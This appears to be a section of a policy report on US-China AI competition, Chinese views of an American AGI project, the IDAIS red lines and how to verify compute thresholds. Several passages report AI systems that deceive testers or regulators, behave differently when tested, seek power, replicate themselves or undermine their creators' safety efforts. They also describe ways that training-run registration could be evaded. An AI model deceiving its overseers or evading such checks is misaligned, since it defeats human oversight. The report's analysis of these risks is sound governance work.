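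CISS published the essay collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) in June 2026. Three of its contributors discuss the competition that an American AI Manhattan Project would intensify, though none of the essays uses the phrase "Manhattan Project".

Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, argues that talk of "winning the AI race" makes safety cooperation politically difficult just when both countries most need it. Officials who treat every advance by one side as a loss for the other will find it hard to justify sharing information about risks. Xiao also warns that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government in a crisis may mistake a malfunction for an attack.

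Events have since supported only part of this argument. The two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026 while American officials were still talking about winning, so race language has not prevented all cooperation. Xiao also asks Washington to change its mindset without asking the same of Beijing. In April 2025 Xi had urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, according to *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025). *Beyond the AI Race Reframing U.S.-China Relations in an Age of Uncertainty* (Xiao, 2026) is more balanced, describing the race as a feature of "bilateral discourse".

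Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, contrasts the American and Chinese paths to AGI. In Lu's account, the American path centres on models. The government sets a strategy, pays for basic research and regulates safety, while a handful of companies try to build ever more capable systems. The Chinese path centres on infrastructure and applications. The state coordinates computing networks and data, and opens up factories and public services for trials of many kinds of AI. Lu argues that the American approach produces breakthroughs sooner but may commit the country to a technical route that fails. The Chinese approach spreads the risk, but coordination is expensive and nobody can predict when the breakthroughs will come.

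Lu argues that AGI is so costly and uncertain that neither country can leave it to markets alone, so the contrast is not simply between state and market. Governments, in this view, have to make long-term research affordable and its social risks manageable. Of the three, Lu comes closest to endorsing state leadership of AGI work, but does not want the state to choose the technology and does not connect the state's role with arms control. A government that coordinated dozens of laboratories pursuing different methods would be harder to inspect than one with a single project.

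Qi Haotian of Peking University, who writes about military AI, is blunter about China's own part in the competition. In Qi's view, China and the United States each fear falling behind, interpret the other's deployments as pressure and respond with equal or greater resources, so both could "win the race but lose security". Qi considers this worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which states that only want to protect themselves end up threatening each other, because both countries also hope to use AI to change the balance in their favour.

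Qi warns that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons before it lost them. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so its leaders would have particular reason to worry about an American programme that promised a decisive lead. However, Qi discusses battlefield systems, not AGI programmes, so applying the argument to a national AGI project is an inference.

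### Reports from visitors to China

The most direct claim about how China would respond comes from Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Why a US AI "Manhattan Project" could backfire*. During a two-week trip to China, Todd asked people what might make the country take AGI much more seriously. Most said they did not know, but one suggestion was that the fastest trigger would be a high-profile project led by the American state, especially one that openly sought dominance. Todd concluded that calling for such a project might backfire on Americans who want to keep their lead. If Washington went ahead anyway, Todd thought, it would need much stricter export restrictions, which would deepen the Chinese grievances that already complicate an agreement.

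This evidence is weak. Most people had no answer, so the suggestion does not show a consensus, and people who talk to a visiting Westerner may know little about what China's leaders would decide. Some may also have wanted to discourage an American project.

Accounts of such conversations can also lose detail when repeated. In a comment that Obsolete reprinted, the pseudonymous writer Gwern cited the physicist Steve Hsu's meetings in China as evidence that there was "no Chinese Manhattan Project" and no interest in an AI arms race. In *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, a reader who checked the comment against the transcript called it a "somewhat lossy reflection". In the passage the reader quoted, Hsu reported "quiet confidence" that China would get its AI training done whatever the United States did, which does not imply a lack of interest in competing.

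### Is China racing to AGI?

The American proposal rests on the belief that China is already racing to build AGI. The USCC commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that it was, but Obsolete found no evidence for this in the commission's 793-page report, which mentions AGI only when recommending the American programme. In May 2025, Kuiken argued instead from the assumption that China's "best is behind the curtain" (Washington Times, 2025). Nobody outside China can easily disprove that assumption, and Beijing's reticence encourages it. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, whose author has taken part in many expert dialogues, describes Americans responding to China's silence with speculation, sometimes about a hidden Chinese project.

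Chinese companies and government bodies have publicly shown interest in AGI. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. The city of Beijing and the science ministry backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence when it opened in 2020, and Beijing and Shanghai have since adopted their own AGI programmes. Hannas, Chang and Chou report in *Wuhan's AI Development* that state-funded institutes are also exploring alternatives to large language models, such as AI that learns by acting in real surroundings.

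Johnson goes further and argues that AGI is now a national goal, pointing to the "AI+" plan of August 2025, which has milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. This argument relies on reading the plan's references to AI agents and foundation models as references to AGI. As ChinaTalk explained in a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic, the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or merely "general-purpose AI". The Politburo used the term in the spring of 2023, and a People's Daily article soon afterwards explained it in the more modest sense. In June 2026, Lu still wrote that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI.

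Even the Beijing institute looks less like a Manhattan Project on closer inspection. Its best-known project is Tong Tong, a simulated child who started out handling toys in one virtual room and now does chores and solves problems in a virtual town. The institute's director, Song-Chun Zhu, told CGTN that most company leaders who talk about AGI use the term to raise money and attract attention, according to Geopolitechs. Zhu favours a rival approach and may be too dismissive, but his remark is a reason not to treat every executive's ambition as state policy.

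Spending figures also support the sceptics. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI across the economy and are not aiming for AGI. Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the about $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. ChinaTalk noted that the Bank of China's five-year programme of 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion), which sounds closer to a national effort, also covers chips, robotics, new materials and much else. One funding round from the industry ministry listed AGI as a priority but envisaged data centres with only 1,024 AI processors, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

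Small budgets do not prove a lack of ambition, because American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy, and a method that needed less computing power would also cost less. But ChinaTalk's sceptic replied that China had added an estimated million AI chips in 2024 and scattered them among small, often underused clusters. A government determined to reach AGI first would presumably have started by concentrating more of them.

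In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke also found no sign of a major investment in "a Manhattan-type Project for AGI". They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. Similarly, Di argues from the Chinese side in *China's AI Strategy* that Americans pursue "the singularity", the moment when machines surpass people, while China seeks practical returns. Di's description flatters China, but it is consistent with the country's spending.

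As of late 2026, there is no public sign that Beijing has concentrated its resources in one national AGI project, although some Chinese companies want to build AGI and public bodies fund research under that name. A secret programme is possible, but one large enough to rival the leading American companies would be difficult to hide.

### Would state control make an agreement easier?

No Chinese official or scholar in the sources discussed here argues that a state-run American project would help arms control. Chinese authors support some steps in the arguments for and against this view, but outsiders have to supply the rest.

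| Step in the argument | What Chinese sources assert | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer parties would have to agree | No direct support | The whole step |
| Each government would clearly be responsible for its own project | Lu: markets alone cannot manage the risks of AGI | That a government would accept limits or inspection |
| A state project would be more secretive | Sun Chenghao of CISS: strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much openness soon | That governments would treat AGI as such a capability |
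| Military framing would increase mistrust | Xiao: race language already hampers safety cooperation | That a state project would make this worse |
| China would start a matching programme | Qi: each side responds to the other's military AI; one suggestion in Todd's notes: an American project would be the fastest trigger | That Beijing would respond to an AGI project in this way |

The case for state control is strongest when applied to the United States. Several private companies now build America's most advanced models, and Washington would need new laws or contracts to hold them all to a limit it had negotiated. With a single government project, Washington could order compliance directly and give inspectors a short list of sites. It also could not blame a violation on a company it did not control. These advantages depend on the project replacing private AGI work. If it only added government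 contracts, as the USCC proposed, China would still have to worry about the companies.

Beijing has less need for an AI Manhattan Project because it already has considerable power over private developers. According to ChinaTalk, Baidu showed a version of its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence before it could offer it to the general public. Licensing lets a government constrain companies without owning their laboratories. The United States could gain some of the same advantage through its own licensing law, without announcing a race.

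A simple bargain between two state projects would also be difficult because China does not appear to have a national AGI project, so it would have nothing equivalent to offer in exchange for limits on the American one. China could start a project in response, which would make negotiations more symmetrical, but the American project would then have helped create the rival it was meant to beat.

Secrecy would make verification harder, because outsiders can test a commercial model once it is released, but a government might never release a model built for its armed forces. The Genesis Mission is mostly about science, yet Trump's order already provides for classified material and strict vetting of outside partners. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* argues that a secret project's electricity use and the movements of leading researchers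 would give it away, and that China might consider a limited attack to stop it. China could then have reason to fear the project without knowing enough to trust American promises about it.

Those who argue that China would match an American project usually cite historical precedents. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* cites the Soviet response to the American atomic bomb as an example of how a project aimed at dominance provokes a rival. The parallel is imperfect because the Soviet Union had seen the bomb destroy two cities, whereas China would be responding to a promise of AGI.

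China's semiconductor industry offers a closer precedent, and better evidence than Todd's conversations. Chan describes China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips as "Manhattan Project-like". China had been building up the industry for decades, but by Chan's account American restrictions under Trump and Biden made this a much more urgent national effort. The restrictions denied China something it needed immediately, which an American AGI project would not do by itself. Still, China's response shows that Beijing can move from a broad industrial policy to a concentrated national programme when American actions convince it that falling behind is dangerous.

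## Red lines and verification in proposals by scientists and scholars

Neither Beijing nor Washington appears to have publicly proposed a way to check the other's AI laboratories, but scientists from both countries have. Since 2023, senior researchers and governance experts from China and the West have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists convened the first meeting, near Oxford: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records their warning that future AI systems might escape human control altogether.

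### The Beijing meeting

The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute that the city government and the science ministry helped set up. The Safe AI Forum was then a project of FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California.

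About two dozen people signed the resulting statement, including Bengio, Yao, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. Several Chinese signatories have had official or advisory roles:

- Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister.
- Xue Lan of Tsinghua has chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance.
- Zeng Yi of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences served on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI.

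The chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, both Chinese companies that build large models, also signed. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists no serving official of a Chinese ministry among the signatories.

On the second day the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The press release reports that officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", but it does not name or quote them. Organisers have an incentive to report a warm reception, and officials can praise a document without committing to anything. The philosopher Toby Ord, who signed the statement, told Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024) that there had been "remarkable agreement" among those present, who had chosen to attend a meeting on AI safety.

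### The five red lines

A red line is a capability or behaviour that AI systems must never have or show, whoever builds them. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five, and the signatories expected to add more.

| Red line | What it rules out | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous replication or improvement** | A system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance; building a new system of similar or greater ability counts | How much human assistance is enough |
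| **Power seeking** | Actions by a system that "unduly" increase its power and influence | When an increase is undue |
| **Assisting weapon development** | Systems that "substantially" increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | How much help is substantial |
| **Cyberattacks** | A system that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm | The size of the loss |
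| **Deception** | A system that can "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines | How often it must succeed |

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern abilities that testers could look for before a system is released, while the line on power seeking concerns behavior that may become visible only in use. The deception line protects the other tests, because a system that can hide its abilities from an examiner could pass any of them.

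The red line on weapons covers "actors" in general, with no exception for governments. Read literally, it would forbid an AI system that substantially helped America's or China's own nuclear weapon designers. A state-run AI project would be more likely than a company to cross this line, and the Genesis Mission already includes nuclear weapons work.

The red line on replication has become harder to apply since 2024. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described AI systems as increasingly automating the work of building their successors. People still approve that work, but the red line also requires human assistance, and the signatories did not say how much.

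### How the signatories would enforce the lines

The signatories wanted governments to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above "certain compute [computing power] or capability thresholds", but gave no figures. Registration would let each government see the most advanced AI within its borders and help it stop dangerous models from spreading. The signatories did not ask governments to share their registers with one another.

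They also proposed an international audit of countries' AI regulations, rather than of laboratories. Access to global markets would depend on whether a country's regulations met global standards. This could put pressure on companies that sell abroad. It would put much less on a secret government project that sold nothing, although other countries could still punish that government by shutting out its commercial firms.

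Developers would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems would not cross the lines. The signatories wanted scientists to develop tests for each line before systems came close to crossing it. They also called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

These proposals cover more of what an arms control agreement must settle than any of China's official texts on AI do. They specify what is forbidden, who must prove compliance and what a country would lose by falling short. But they set no thresholds and don't provide for laboratory inspections by inspectors from outside the country.

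### What changed between Venice and London

The scientists met again in Venice in September 2024 to work on enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) has three main proposals:

- **Emergency preparedness.** National safety authorities would coordinate through an international body. They would register models, report incidents, prepare contingency plans and agree on "tripwires", or warning signs that demand a response.
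- **Safety assurance.** A developer whose model passed a set level of ability would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that the system is safe, before deploying it. Independent auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records.
- **Verification research.** Governments and donors would pay for methods of checking safety claims made by developers "and potentially other states".

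The signatories' main addition was verification between states. One government would check another's declarations of large training runs, eventually by combining independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories kept the Beijing red lines as examples and market access as a possible incentive. They replaced the demand for a third of research budgets with a call for funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global AI research spending.

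In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists discussed deception by AI systems. The signatories wrote that some systems had already shown the ability and inclination to undermine their creators' safety efforts. According to the organisers' summary, the scientists asked for mandatory safety evaluations, monitoring before and after release, and research into systems that are safe by design. They also called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The summary does not mention registration, market access or a share of research budgets.

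The statement from the London meeting of April 2026 instead addresses terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in full. The signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked the United States and China in particular to coordinate prevention.

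Some of the London measures are more specific than anything in the earlier statements. Governments and developers would agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and, where necessary, a delay in a model's release. A "legal compact" would make this binding. Authorities would get early access to models that might help people make biological weapons, under a tiered system like the one for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen their orders.

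But the London statement contains no red lines, no international audit and no method for one state to check another. Each leading country would build its own capacity to test models. This is politically easier because both governments can treat criminals and terrorists as a common enemy without opening their laboratories to each other. Two months earlier, the *NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026* (2026), from an American non-profit and a Chinese arms control association, had similarly called for cooperation against non-state misuse of biotechnology.

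The London signatories also wrote that delays were particularly important for "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall. By signing, Yao and Zhang endorsed a restriction that fits poorly with the Chinese government's promotion of open-source AI.

### What a register of training runs would show

Suppose a country requires laboratories to register every training run above 10²⁶ operations. A laboratory there has 25,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together they perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a run using all of them crosses the threshold after 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. A 150-day run would use about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the laboratory would have to register it.

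The government would then know who was training a large model, and presumably where, when and with how much computing power. It would not know whether the model could plan a cyberattack or mislead a tester. An auditor would still need:

- chip and electricity records, to check that the declared total is true;
- the finished model, to test it against the red lines;
- proof that the model under test is the one the laboratory trained;
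- notice of later training, which can add abilities;
- a list of who holds copies.

The laboratory could also have undeclared runs. To address this, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log all their computing work, including the chips, users, models and data involved. They concede that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown if companies tried to cheat, but they think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%.

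Missing even 6% of such chips might be too much. In a fleet of 100,000, the 6,000 undetected chips could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, which is below the registration threshold but may be enough to train a very capable model.

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on X that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many of them considerably fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. A registration threshold at that level would therefore have covered only a minority of the year's Claude models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the figure within a day in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), so Chinese specialists are likely to have it in mind if Washington ever proposes such a limit.

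In *backslashN's Shortform* on the online forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Some of these plans would let developers publish better training methods because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If small clusters are enough, that protection fails. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest Claude models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations, so a threshold could catch the most dangerous ones. Nesov's estimates are informed guesses, but the logic is sound, because a threshold has to match the amount of computing at which dangerous abilities appear, and that amount falls as training methods improve.

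A government could lower the threshold to 10²⁵, but then 2,500 of the chips in the example would reach it in 116 days, and inspectors would have to watch far more sites. The Beijing statement also allows for thresholds based on capability, which would remain meaningful as training became cheaper. However, a developer cannot test a model's capabilities before training it.

Pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, is one possible measure of capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea but noted that pretraining loss does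 not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

State ownership would not solve any of this. A government would no longer have to rely on a company's declaration, but a foreign government would have to rely on a rival state's.

### Narrower proposals from Chinese scholars

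Some Chinese scholars have asked what the Chinese and American governments could agree on now, leaving global rules aside. They work partly through Track II dialogues, talks between scholars, former officials and retired officers that do not bind their governments. CISS and the Brookings Institution in Washington had held 14 rounds on AI and security by June 2026, when CISS published the essays by Xiao and colleagues.

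In that collection, Sun Chenghao of CISS starts from the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control "unrealistic". Nuclear command and control covers the people, procedures and systems through which leaders order, release or hold back nuclear weapons. Sun argues that AI may also bring benefits there, so the two countries should divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps and look for the risks in each. They might, for instance, accept software that sorts satellite images but forbid software that recommends a launch.

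Sun also proposes extending the principle to other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, and to other strategic weapons. China and the United States could promote it together at the UN, but both would have to change their positions, since neither voted for the 2025 resolution on the subject. Sun does not specify which other weapons the principle would cover and suggests that Track II participants begin by defining them.

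Sun, a Chinese scholar, is cautious about anything deeper because secrecy, mistrust and the difficulty of verification complicate talks. This is also an argument against expecting inspections soon. On military matters, Sun would rather build on principles the two sides already share than rush into technical cooperation.

Qi Haotian proposes something smaller still. If an AI system malfunctions or appears to attack, the two governments would quickly exchange a few facts:

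1. the time window of the incident;
2. the sector affected;
3. how confident each side is, at first, about who or what caused it;
4. any signs that someone has faked the evidence;
5. the steps taken to stop it spreading.

The purpose is to establish whether the danger is real and whether it is spreading, and to leave blame for later. If an AI agent running on American servers disrupted a Chinese port, Beijing could ask whether Washington had seen the same agent elsewhere, and Washington could answer without revealing how the agent worked.

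Qi's list would suit the official incident channel and, like that channel, would rely on each side's own reports. In October 2026 the Brookings scholar Kyle Chan recommended a similarly modest start with "selective sharing", in which the two sides could begin by discussing incidents that were already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

### Objections and replies

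Critics find the experts' language too loose to enforce. Futurism called the Venice statement "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they might arise. The signatories answer that a red line comes first and the tests follow, and at Venice they proposed "early-warning thresholds" to show when a model was approaching a red line. Their answer would be more convincing if they had since defined those thresholds, but in London, two years after the Beijing meeting, they were still asking governments and developers to set them.

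In the same Brookings discussion, James Andrew Lewis, an American who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," Lewis said, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. Lewis considered standards and guidelines more realistic. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested non-binding technical exchanges, for example on how to test models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. These exchanges could supply some of the missing data, and the deception red line depends on solving this testing problem.

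No government has signed any of the IDAIS statements, but in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang said that many governments, "including China", had used them as a reference in making policy. Zhang, who helped to found the dialogues, gave no example. Chan thinks the official track "matters a lot" because Chinese participants need approval from the top.

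Governments and companies may also refuse inspections that expose their secrets. Dong, who works at CISS, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that scientists can design independent checks that reveal neither trade secrets nor model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Dong expects such checks to make deception harder and more costly, but not to take the politics out of AI. The Venice signatories also wanted methods that protect privacy, but presented them as a subject for research.

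### Expert statements and official policy

The IDAIS statements are better evidence of what China's government tolerates than of what it wants. The government let the scientists meet in Beijing and Shanghai, and senior officials received them both times. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists two staff members of a think tank under the industry ministry among the Shanghai signatories. They would probably not have signed a text they expected the ministry to reject.

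Some of the scientists' concerns are also common among people with access to China's leaders. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI systems, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects remarks by Xi and other leaders, including a call to ensure that people can "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI, an American research institute, campaigns for an international halt to advanced AI and has reason to look for encouraging signs. This does not prove that the scientists influenced the leaders, since both may have drawn on the same advisers.

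China's 2025 Action Plan overlaps with the scientists' proposals on testing, information sharing and emergency response, but not on international audits, penalties on market access or checks between states, which would be a greater burden on China. Chinese experts have signed on to these ideas without any known rebuke, so a negotiator could raise them in Beijing as more than a foreign demand. Their signatures do not show whether the government would accept them.
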